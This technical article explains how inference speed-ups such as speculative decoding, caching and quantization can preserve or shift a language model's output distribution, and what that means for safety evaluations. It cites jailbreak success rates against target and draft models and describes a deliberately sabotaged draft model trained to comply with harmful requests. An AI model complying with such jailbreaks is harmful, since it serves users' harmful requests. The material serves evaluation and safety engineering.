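# Exact and approximate inference optimizations and what each means for safety guarantees

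## Background: how a model produces text and what a safety claim rests on

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, a program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. Engineers call running a trained model *inference*. Inference is so expensive that companies offering chatbots and programming agents work hard to speed it up. They store numbers with fewer bits, reuse earlier computation, use a small model to predict a large model's output in advance, or skip parts of the computation.

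Safety testing usually covers one copy of the model running on particular software. The developer measures how often it refuses dangerous requests, for example, or whether it can break into a computer network. If engineers later change how the model runs, the system answering users may differ from the one tested. Some speed-ups provably leave every probability unchanged, while others substitute an approximation that may be excellent or worthless. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which part of a 7-billion-parameter model's working memory was stored in 8 bits without calibrating the conversion. The server ran at normal speed, but the model got 0 of 200 school mathematics questions right.

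### From a prompt to a probability

Text enters the model as *tokens*, fragments from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In one *forward pass* the tokens go through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by *weights*, the numbers that training fixed. Out of the last layer comes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, its *logit*. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, the program turns scores into probabilities with

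$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1 they get probabilities of 73% and 27%; at temperature 0.5 the gap widens to 88% and 12%. The program then either draws a token at random with these probabilities (*sampling*) or takes the most probable one every time (*greedy choice*, which people also call temperature 0). It appends the token to the text and runs the next forward pass.

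The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Small changes in the token probabilities can add up to a large change in the probability of the reply, and one different token near the beginning can make the rest of the reply completely different.

### Why decoding is slow

Inside each layer, an operation called *attention* lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with all the keys so far, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the notation of Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, that is

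$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server can compute them once and keep them. This store is the *KV cache*. It grows with every token, and for long texts it gets big. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits per number. Patel and Singh put its cache for a single conversation at 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after 128,000. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives about 500 KB per token.

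Inference has two phases, *prefill* and *decode*. In prefill, the server can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, it writes the reply, and each token has to wait for the one before. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory.

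By a rough calculation, a processor spends far more time during decode reading memory than doing arithmetic. An A100, a common data-center processor, reads its main memory at about 2 terabytes a second and performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026). Producing one token with the 70-billion-parameter model requires reading all 140 GB of weights, which takes 70 milliseconds at that speed. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes under half a millisecond. (The weights do not fit on one A100, but splitting them over several cards shortens both times by the same factor.) The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time. *LLaMCAT* (2025) similarly reports that their use during decode can fall below 1%. The imbalance has grown as hardware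 has developed. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Most of the speed-ups follow from this imbalance. If reading memory is the bottleneck, engineers can reduce how much the processor has to read or produce more tokens from each reading. Batching produces more tokens by using one pass over the weights to serve many users' requests at once, though each request still has its own KV cache. *Speculative decoding* can produce more tokens per reading even for a single user. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The benefit depends on the load. The vLLM team, which develops a widely used open-source serving program, says the extra work adds almost no time when the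 server handles one request at a time (vLLM, 2026). At 256 requests, the drafted tokens compete with real ones for the same arithmetic capacity, and enough rejected drafts make the server slower.

### Three levels of sameness

In the strictest sense, a faster model is "the same" as the original if both return the same result bit for bit. This is possible but laborious. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) describes *Unimatch*, a system that made a serving program and a training program return the same result for each of 16.6 billion tokens, although the two programs divided the work among processors differently. Without Unimatch, they disagreed on 88.2% of tokens.

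A weaker standard is an identical distribution, where every possible reply keeps its probability but individual samples may differ. An even weaker standard is no measurable difference in behavior, meaning that a test of some size did not detect one.

A toy case shows the difference between identical bytes, identical distributions and no measurable difference. Suppose a model answers one forbidden question with a single word, "No" with probability 0.99 and "Yes" with probability 0.01. If it runs twice with fresh random numbers, the distribution is the same both times, but the two words differ in about 2% of such pairs. If compressing the model raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.02, the expected number of "Yes" answers in 100 trials is one for the original and two for the compressed model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over a million requests, however, the compressed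 model would answer "Yes" about 20,000 times and the original about 10,000 times.

The strict standard does imply the weaker ones, but only if it holds for every prompt and every random draw. Identical bytes in the few cases somebody checked do not guarantee an identical distribution.

Research papers draw similar distinctions under different names. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) separates bit-exact compression from "distribution-lossless" compression, which keeps the next-token distribution practically indistinguishable from the original, and from "task-lossless" compression, which only preserves benchmark scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) sorts optimizations by whether they leave the computed function unchanged, change the function but keep the output distribution, or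 change the distribution. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reserves "exact" for bit-identical output, which is stricter than the usage here.

In what follows, an *exact optimization* is one whose output distribution equals the original model's in real-number arithmetic. An *approximate optimization* changes that distribution.

| Method | What it saves | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding with strict verification | Decode steps of the large model | Exact |
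| Caching and reusing keys and values of shared text | Repeated prefill | Exact |
| Batching, reordered attention arithmetic, splitting work across processors | Idle time and memory traffic | Exact |
| Speculative decoding with relaxed verification | Still more decode steps | Approximate |
| Quantization (fewer bits per number) | Memory and bandwidth | Approximate |
| Eviction (deleting entries from the KV cache) | Cache memory and the time to read it | Approximate |
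| Sparse attention (skipping some earlier tokens) | Attention arithmetic and cache reads | Approximate |
| Pruning, low-rank factors, skipped layers | Weights to store, read or multiply | Approximate |

The words "in real-number arithmetic" matter in that definition because processors round their results. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 when only three significant digits are kept. Because of this rounding, the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the total. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, which is why a commercial model may give two different replies to the same request even at temperature 0. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* therefore promises losslessness only up to the precision of the hardware. Kübler and colleagues think rounding blurs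 the line between lossless and lossy methods. It does in practice, but the distinction is still useful because a correctly programmed exact method deviates only through rounding, while an approximate method's deviation has no such limit.

The "correctly programmed" condition can also fail in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used strict speculative decoding as a control because its true effect on quality had to be zero. During development, the control exposed two implementation defects that would otherwise have been mistaken for effects of the optimization.

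### The reference is whatever someone tested

The *reference configuration* is the combination of weights, precision, software and settings on which the safety tests ran, and the *served configuration* is the combination used to answer users. The reference does not have to be a 16-bit model. Kübler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's gpt-oss natively uses a mixed-precision 4-bit format. If a lab evaluates such a model in that format, the 4-bit version is the reference, and its low precision does not weaken the results. A 16-bit conversion of that model would then differ from the configuration the lab tested.

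A model's name does not identify which configuration is running. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how operators quantize a model for deployment but keep the old name, even though quantization changes the model's numerical behavior.

The definition should also include the inference software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same 16-bit weights through six inference programs, with greedy choice and one request at a time. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the score on school mathematics ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%, and one program gave a different answer from the reference library on 27.37% of the questions. The same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points. These results were close to the worst case. The score of a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen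 family varied by only 0.09 points on the same mathematics test. Some of the variation also came from default settings that differ between programs, which a careful operator could align, but only if they knew about the differences.

### What a safety claim can assert

"The model is safe" is too vague for anyone to tell whether it still holds after a configuration change. More specific claims come in several kinds, which are sensitive to different changes. The figures in these examples are invented.

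- Average rates: the model refuses 98% of a fixed collection of harmful prompts.
- Rare events: fewer than one conversation in a million ends with the model encouraging self-harm. Few test sets are large enough to check this directly.
- Capability ceilings: the model fails at all twenty of a set of network intrusions, even with expert prompting. An optimization that makes the model a little worse would normally leave this claim standing.
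- Obedience to system instructions, the text that an operator places ahead of the conversation: a bank's assistant never discusses other customers, whatever the user types. The claim needs those instructions to keep their influence after tens of thousands of further tokens.
- Claims that rest on reading activations (the numbers passing between layers) or written reasoning: a detector attached to the twentieth layer catches 95% of deceptive replies. The replies can stay as they were while the numbers feeding the detector move.
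- Privacy and timing: one customer cannot work out from response times what another customer asked. The output distribution has no bearing on this, so even an exact optimization can break it.
- Cost to an attacker: finding a prompt that defeats the safeguards takes 10,000 attempts. Faster and cheaper inference changes what those attempts cost.
- Formal proofs: no input within a stated range can make the model give a certain output. Such a theorem is about specific weights and specific arithmetic. A looser relative appears in *ProCerDCL* (2026), which attaches probabilistic certificates to image classifiers after a compiler has optimized them.

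### Putting a number on the difference

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ it equals $1 - \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$, and in the toy example it is 0.01. Helcig and colleagues report one minus this distance, averaged over many positions in a text, as the *expected acceptance rate*. A rate of 0.99 means that the two models produce the same token 99% of the time when their random draws are paired to match as often as possible.

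They use 0.99 as their threshold for distribution-lossless compression. The toy model scores exactly 0.99, even though its forbidden answer is twice as likely as before. Their measure also covers only the ten tokens that the original model finds most probable, which leaves out most of the places where a rare bad token could appear. These limitations matter a good deal for claims about rare events, though not much for benchmark accuracy.

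*KL divergence* is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, measured in nats. In the toy example it is about 0.003. It adds up over the tokens of a reply, so 0.003 nats per token, averaged over text that the original model wrote, comes to 1.5 nats over 500 tokens. This total, rather than the per-token figure, limits how far a safety rate can move.

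Helcig and colleagues compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 5.59 bits per weight with a divergence of 0.004 nats per token. Verma, who uses fast inference to generate training text, rejects any lossy speed-up with a divergence above 0.05, and measured 7.61 for one 8-bit KV cache. At 7.61 nats, tokens that the original model produced are about 2,000 times less likely under the accelerated one, by geometric mean, which makes it a different model for most purposes.

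Both distances require access to probabilities. If only the replies are available, an evaluator can give two configurations the same prompts, label each reply (right or wrong, refused or answered), and compare the labels prompt by prompt. This *paired comparison* is much more precise than comparing two overall scores, because prompts that both configurations handle alike cancel out. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in a typical case, where half the answers are right and a tenth of all answers change, ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

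*Shift* is the change in the overall rate, and *churn* is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. Kübler and colleagues tested versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 25,282 questions. One version with 8-bit numbers had a churn of 8.71% and a shift of 0.04 points, with roughly 1,100 answers going from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. A version with an 8-bit KV cache had nearly the same churn, 9.03%, but a shift of 0.79 points, with about 1,240 answers going from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a gap that large would occur about twice in 100,000 tries.

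Churn has a *noise floor*, the amount caused by changes that should not matter. Rerunning the original Llama flipped 1.31% of the answers. Sampling adds far more. At temperature 0.7, Kaplan found that an unmodified model gave matching answers across runs on only 31 of 40 hard problems. This noise makes counts of flips in one direction hard to interpret. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) defines "safety erosion" as the rate at which the optimized model fails to refuse prompts that the 16-bit model refused. Random flips alone would push that rate above zero, so it should be compared with the count of opposite flips or with a rerun of the original.

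A statistically insignificant shift is weak evidence that two configurations are equivalent, since a test with ten prompts would miss almost any difference. *Equivalence testing* instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The tester sets the largest tolerable difference in advance and declares the configurations equivalent only if the whole confidence interval fits inside that margin. How a lab should choose the margin is a separate problem. Kaplan used a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, with 220 prompts. A 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed, but a 3-bit version did not.

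The two kinds of test can disagree. On a Llama model, strict speculative decoding, which provably leaves the output distribution unchanged, scored 0.14 points below the original, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The loss is statistically significant by the ordinary test, but the whole interval lies within Kaplan's margin. A single result of that size could be due to chance or a bug, and the theorem can't be used to determine which.

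## Speculative decoding with strict verification

Whether speculative decoding is exact depends on the rule the target model uses to check the draft model's tokens. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and, independently, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced a strict rule that makes it exact. This matters for safety because draft models are often much easier to misuse than their targets. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 200 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, failed 89.5% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 19.5% of the time against its 0.6-billion-parameter draft model. The strict rule prevents this weakness from affecting the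 output, but the looser acceptance rules covered in a later section remove that protection.

### One round of the algorithm

Write $p$ for the target's distribution over the next token and $q$ for the draft's. A round goes like this:

1. The draft model writes a block of $\gamma$ tokens, one after another. Five is a common choice.
2. The target reads the whole block in one forward pass. This yields $p$ at every drafted position and at the position just after the block.
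3. The program goes through the block from left to right and accepts each drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1,\, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the *residual* distribution, which is the positive part of $p-q$ scaled to sum to one:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_{y}\max(0,\; p(y)-q(y))}$$

5. It then throws away the rest of the block, because those tokens continued a text that no longer exists, and starts a new round. If it accepted the entire block, it draws one bonus token directly from $p$.

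Each round therefore adds between one and $\gamma+1$ tokens. At temperature 0, the target puts all its probability on one token, so the program accepts a drafted token only if it is the target's top choice, and otherwise writes the top choice.

### Why the output follows the target's distribution

A token $x$ can enter the text in two ways. The draft may propose it and the program accept it, which happens with probability

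$$q(x)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)=\min(p(x),q(x)).$$

Summing this over all tokens gives the overall chance of acceptance, $\beta=\sum_x \min(p(x),q(x))$, which is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions.

Alternatively, the program rejects the proposal, with probability $1-\beta$, and draws $x$ as the replacement. The positive part of $p-q$ is the same thing as $p-\min(p,q)$, and it sums to $1-\beta$. So the scaling in the residual exactly cancels the probability of reaching this step:

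$$P(x)=\min(p(x),q(x))+(1-\beta)\cdot\frac{p(x)-\min(p(x),q(x))}{1-\beta}=p(x).$$

The same argument applies at each position, given the text before it. A reply's probability is the product of these conditional probabilities, so every complete reply has the same probability as under the target model alone.

The proof does not require $q$ to be accurate. Leviathan and colleagues note that even random guessing would preserve the output. They used a table of word pairs as the draft for an 11-billion-parameter translation model. About a fifth of its guesses passed, which gave an estimated 1.25-fold speed-up.

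### A draft that wants to comply

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the next token determines whether the reply refuses, complies or does something else. Suppose also that the target model nearly always refuses, while the draft model usually complies.

| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, $p$ | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Draft, $q$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chance of acceptance if proposed | 1 | 0.033 | 0.80 |
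| Proposed and accepted | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Added by replacement | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The draft proposes "comply" 60% of the time, but the program accepts only one in thirty of those proposals, so it outputs "comply" this way 2% of the time. The total accepted mass is 0.40. "Refuse" is the only token to which the target gives more probability than the draft does, so the residual contains only "refuse", and the remaining 0.60 becomes refusals.

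Drawing the replacement from the residual matters more than it may seem. If a programmer drew it from $p$ instead, the output probabilities would be 0.84, 0.032 and 0.128. The model would comply 60% more often than it should, even though every replacement came from the safe target.

What a badly aligned draft does cost is speed. If each token has the same chance $\alpha$ of acceptance, Leviathan and colleagues show that one target pass yields on average

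$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With five drafted tokens, that is 3.7 at an acceptance rate of 0.8, and 1.7 at the 0.40 of the example. It never falls below one, though drafting also takes time. The measurements by Zhang, Wang and colleagues fit this picture. Strict speculation sped up the Qwen pair 1.81-fold on school mathematics but only 1.05-fold on jailbreak prompts.

### What the guarantee requires

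Leviathan and colleagues define $p$ and $q$ as the distributions after the program has applied the temperature and any cut-off for improbable tokens. Normally the program applies the same settings to both models. Strictly, the proof only requires that $p$ include the settings the user asked for and that $q$ be the distribution the draft token came from. Suppose the draft model in the example always proposes its most probable token, "comply", but the program still divides by 0.60 instead of 1. The program then accepts one proposal in thirty and replaces the rest with refusals. The output probabilities are 0.967 for refusing, 0.033 for complying and 0 for the remaining token, so the output doesn't match the target's distribution and complies more often than the target would.

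The target must also be the same model that was tested. *SpecPilot* (2026), which describes an automated search for faster speculative decoders, calls a decoder lossless only if the checking pass uses the exact target weights. A checking pass in lower precision can change tokens even where the target gives one token a clearly higher probability. With exact weights, only rounding changed the tokens. Where two texts first diverged, the log probabilities of the competing tokens differed by at most 0.232 nats, meaning one was at most about 1.26 times as likely as the other.

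Errors in the code can also change the output. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) examines published programs that speculate for several users at once. This is difficult because each user's text grows by a different number of tokens per round, and the program has to keep the position numbers and the KV cache in step. At temperature 0, two programs, BSP and DSD, matched ordinary decoding on between 0% and 3.5% of the texts. They ran at competitive speed but produced endless repetitions or "unknown" symbols. One of DSD's errors is especially relevant to safety because it drew the bonus token, which is never checked, from the draft model. With the draft model in the example, the bonus token would be "comply" 60% of the time.

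A correct implementation by Zhang, Dey and colleagues matched 90.8% to 97.3% of the texts. They attribute the mismatches to rounding, and a control experiment with vLLM supports this explanation. On an H100 processor, with arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on the batch, speculative output matched on all 80 prompts. With the ordinary routines it matched on 62, but batched decoding without speculation also matched on only 66.

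Such errors are hard to catch with the usual tests. *SpecPilot* notes that tests requiring identical text reject correct systems, and that faulty systems still pass tests of benchmark accuracy.

### Branching drafts and extra heads

Many newer systems draft a tree instead of a single chain. The draft model proposes several alternatives at a position, and the target model scores all branches in one pass. If the program rejects one alternative, it tries the next against an updated residual distribution. The output still follows the target model's distribution exactly, provided each alternative is sampled at random from the distribution that the formula uses.

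Choosing the draft's $k$ most probable tokens breaks that condition if the program then treats them as random draws. In a test where many tokens were plausible, Zhou, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TreeSpark*, measured a total variation distance of 0.46 from the target. When draft and target are similar, the top candidate nearly always passes verification, so the most probable token appears in the output too often. The effect on safety depends on the prompt. The model would almost always refuse a prompt that it should refuse 90% of the time under the target distribution, and would almost always comply with one where the target complies 60% of the time.

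There are several ways to keep the guarantee:

- Zhou and colleagues draw the alternatives at random without replacement, and prove that this preserves the target's distribution. The program has to reserve each place in the tree before it sees the token that will fill it, and must not discard or reorder draws according to their values. In the same test, the deviation was about what direct sampling from the target produces by chance.
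- A program can keep the deterministic choice but account for it honestly, as a proposal with probability one. *RheoSampling* (2026) explains that this applies to the dynamic trees of EAGLE, a popular family of drafting methods. The target then accepts the draft's top token with the target's own probability for it. In the example, "comply" would pass 2% of the time.
- The program can draw the target's own token at each position and accept the draft only where it matches. *DARTree* (2026) describes this procedure in a system called DFlash. *DominoTree* (2026) uses it too, and points out that it is lossless whether the draft tokens are random or not. The reason is plain: every token in the output is one that the target drew. The price is a lower acceptance rate, 0.29 instead of 0.40 in the example.
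- *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) goes further and uses the same random numbers for drafting and checking. The text is then the same sequence that ordinary sampling would have given with those numbers, and not merely a sample from the same distribution.

Multi-head drafting, as in Medusa, replaces the separate draft model with extra output layers on the target model that predict several tokens ahead. In the proof, these heads are another source of $q$, so strict verification works as before. If an engineer adjusts the target's own weights while training the heads, the guarantee still holds, but for the adjusted model, and safety tests of the original model don't count as tests of the adjusted one.

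### What "lossless" covers in serving software

Serving programs differ in what their documentation promises. To support its claim, vLLM tests whether samples from its acceptance routine converge to the target distribution and whether speculative and ordinary decoding agree when both are greedy. Its rejection sampler documentation adds that the routine strictly follows the algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues and draws the bonus token only from the target's probabilities. AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* makes the stronger promise of bit-exact output under greedy decoding. The vLLM experiments on NVIDIA processors give reason to check that promise before relying on it, though they don't refute it for Amazon's chips.

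Some programs offer both exact and approximate acceptance as options for speculative decoding. Modular's inference software, for example, lets an operator choose among "greedy", "residual", "typical-acceptance" and "logit-comparison", and separately relax acceptance while the model is thinking, according to its documentation. A safety team therefore can't tell which guarantee applies just from knowing that speculative decoding is on.

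Even a correctly chosen setting can run different code from what its name suggests. In *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, vLLM contributor bedeks (2026) reported that one version of the program never passed the draft's probabilities to the acceptance routine, which fell back on a method that doesn't use them. If the fallback treats each drafted token as if it were proposed with probability 1, the output distribution is still $p$ and only the acceptance rate suffers. But an operator could learn this only from the code or from a test.

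### Kadadekar's safety test

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most direct test of strict speculation on safety prompts. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, used vLLM to run three pairs of small models. The targets were a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion, each paired with a smaller draft model from the same family. The 953 prompts were 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about social bias, 50 about common misconceptions, and 485 ordinary knowledge and science questions. Pattern-matching classifiers labeled the replies, and another language model labeled some of them as a cross-check.

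To pass, a configuration had to meet two criteria on each task. The shift had to fall within 3 percentage points in an equivalence test, and *Cohen's h* had to stay below 0.1. Cohen's h measures the difference between two rates on a scale that stretches the ends near 0% and 100%. At a rate of 50%, an h of 0.1 corresponds to about 5 points. Kadadekar also counted how many replies were identical byte for byte.

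With strict verification, 2,592 of 2,859 replies (90.66%) were identical to the target model's own. Of the 267 that differed, 10 changed the safety classifier's verdict and one changed the capability scoring result. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. Refusal rates on AdvBench were the same with and without speculation, at 79%, 97% and 98% for the three model pairs.

Kadadekar tried to sabotage the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft by training it on 12,800 pairs from a human-preference dataset, with the labels for the better and worse replies swapped. On its own, the original draft refused 93% of harmful requests, while the sabotaged draft refused 2%. Paired with the unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, the sabotaged draft did not change any bytes in 4,006 replies. A draft compressed to 4 bits gave the same result.

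This result follows from the mathematics at temperature 0, and Kadadekar presents it as a check on working software rather than a discovery. The check has a gap because it compares the replies with those obtained using the ordinary draft, not with those of the target alone. If the server had silently kept the ordinary draft loaded, it would also have produced 4,006 identical replies. A fall in the acceptance rate would rule this out, but the paper doesn't include the acceptance rates that Kadadekar recorded for each request.

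The sample sizes are also smaller than they look. The 4,006 replies come from the same 953 prompts, run once under each of two acceptance rules, plus 420 of those prompts run at five different draft lengths. Only 953 replies used the strict rule. Kadadekar calls the other rule "typical acceptance", a looser standard, but it may not have been looser, because the vLLM setting behind it is named "probabilistic", which bedeks describes as rejection sampling with the draft's probabilities. Half of the 48,072 replies in the extended experiments add no information, because they come from repeating runs with two random seeds, which gave identical text at temperature 0.

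By Kadadekar's own calculation, a single comparison could reliably detect only shifts of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points, and pooling the runs lowers this minimum to about 4.3. These figures are hard to reconcile with claims of equivalence within 3 points. For a refusal rate of 79% on 100 prompts, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference between two runs extends about 9.5 points either way. Pairing the prompts narrows the interval considerably when few labels change. But even if no label changes in 100 prompts, the true rate of change could be as high as 3%.

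Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons in the core experiment passed. The other two were on knowledge and science tests where both arms scored 100%, which is surprising for models this small. Kadadekar discounts these two comparisons as artifacts of the interval formula.

A clearer problem is that the abstract and body contradict each other about the bf16 arm. In this arm, Kadadekar reran the three pairs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer significant digits than the format in the core experiment. According to the abstract, 36% to 53% of the output changed, but the body gives that range as the share that stayed identical (39.92%, 36.15% and 52.70% for the three pairs). If the body is right, between 47% and 64% of the replies changed.

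The safety rates moved by up to 2.7 points, and the paper marks all nine comparisons as passing the 3-point test. The largest shift, on the jailbreak prompts, can't pass at these sample sizes. With 120 prompts, the 90% interval would reach about 5 points even if every changed label went in the same direction. Counting each prompt seven times, as the AdvBench totals do, would only lower that to about 3.6 points. This arm also compares two number formats with speculation on in both, so it is evidence about rounding more than about speculation.

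Kadadekar chose the cutoff of 0.1 for Cohen's h after seeing the data and says so in the paper. The headline maximum of 0.024 covers only AdvBench; the maximum on the jailbreak prompts in the bf16 arm was 0.054. Neither point matters much, since both values are small by any convention. With speculation, a 70-billion-parameter Llama target refused 83.9% of harmful requests, but Kadadekar never ran that target without speculation and rightly doesn't count the result as a pass.

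So the study is decent evidence that one version of vLLM had no gross safety-relevant error for small models at temperature 0. The main reason to believe that a bad draft can't corrupt the output is the proof.

### A discrepancy, and higher temperatures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report results that point the other way. They ran strict speculation as a baseline for their study of looser rules, at temperature 0 and usually in batches of 32, and measured how much of the gap between draft and target each method retains. The Llama pair retained 0.909 of the gap on jailbreak prompts. This works out to attacks failing about 84% of the time, against 91.5% for the target alone, a difference of roughly 15 prompts out of 200. The Qwen pair scored nearly 7 points below its target on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the text that the model processes, but slightly above it on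 jailbreaks.

A correct implementation should show no such loss apart from rounding, and rounding would normally flip labels in both directions. The Llama gap is about 2.3 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, and it is the largest gap in four safety comparisons, so it could be due to chance. It could also come from noise in the language model that judged the replies or from a mistake in the code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

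There is less evidence for higher temperatures, where the code is easier to get wrong. At temperature 0 a program only has to compare two tokens, but when it samples it has to use the ratio $p/q$ and the residual. Chen and colleagues tested sampling with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. At temperature 0.8, it scored 47.0% on programming problems with speculation and 45.1% without, a difference of three problems out of 164. Its scores for summarizing news articles were also almost the same. The tree deviation measured by Zhou and colleagues and the convergence test in vLLM are more direct tests of the sampling code, but none of these tests covered refusals. Kadadekar searched for published safety rates with and without speculation and found only one pair, from a scheme designed to *change* safety behavior.

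A test with a sabotaged draft model would be more informative at temperature 1 than at 0, because a large disagreement between the models makes errors in the residual easier to see. The target's logits give the correct probabilities at any position, so an evaluator can compare them with counts of the tokens the server produces. In the three-token example, drawing replacements from $p$ instead of the residual raises the probability of "comply" from 2% to 3.2%. A test with about 1,200 draws would detect this error 80% of the time.

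## Caching of earlier computation

Caching is exact because it returns numbers that the model would otherwise compute again, so it doesn't need the acceptance rule that strict speculative decoding uses to correct the draft model's errors. However, the stored numbers must belong to the text the model is processing, and serving programs have sometimes used numbers from other text.

### Why stored keys and values stay valid

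Chat models use *causal* attention, in which no token draws on later ones. In the first layer, the key and value at position $i$ come from the token there and its position. The attention output at that position is a weighted average of the values at positions 1 to $i$, so it depends only on those tokens. The second layer computes its keys and values from the first layer's output, and so on up the stack. The rest of the network handles each position separately, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, point out. So in every layer $\ell$,

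$$k_i^{(\ell)},\; v_i^{(\ell)} = f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_i$ are the tokens up to position $i$ and the weights determine $f_\ell$. Later tokens don't appear in the formula, so adding them can't make a stored entry wrong. Changing an earlier token can.

The same reasoning applies when the next tokens come from a different user. In *prefix caching*, the server reuses the cache when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that this preserves the model's behavior exactly, even if the prompts end differently. If every conversation with a bank's assistant starts with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, the server can process them once and reuse the result for all customers.

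### Blocks and fingerprints

Earlier serving programs reserved one continuous stretch of memory per conversation, big enough for the longest possible text. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of this cache memory held actual keys and values. Their method, *PagedAttention*, splits the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory and keeps a table of each request's blocks. Requests with the same beginning can share blocks, and the program copies a shared block before a request writes to it. vLLM, the serving program they built on this method, handled two to four times as many requests as its predecessors at the same latency. The method is exact because it changes where the vectors are stored but not their values.

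To find reusable blocks, the program computes a *hash* for each one, a short fingerprint of its contents. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule as

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\, \text{block}_j).$$

Each hash includes the one before it, so a match at block $j$ implies a match from the beginning of the text, unless two different texts have the same hash. With four tokens per block, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse two blocks. The server recomputes the other two shared tokens because vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* only stores full blocks.

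### What the cache key must cover

The *cache key* is everything the program compares before it reuses an entry. Reuse is exact if two computations with the same key always give the same vectors. The key therefore has to cover the following, explicitly or by the way the cache is built:

- Every earlier token, in order. If the key covered only a block's own tokens, a paragraph first processed under one company's instructions could turn up in another company's conversation, with the first company's instructions still affecting its vectors.
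- Positions. The same token has different keys and values at different positions. A chained hash covers this automatically, because the number of earlier tokens fixes the position. Without that information, the model would treat tokens as nearer or farther apart than they are.
- The model version. vLLM warns in its guide to reinforcement learning, where the weights change repeatedly, that part of the context may still reflect the old weights if the operator doesn't clear the cache. PSRL's *KV Cache Management* describes two remedies, which are to label each entry with the model version or to delete all entries at every update. If a lab patches a safety flaw but keeps the old cache, the new weights will read instructions that the old weights processed, a combination nobody has tested.
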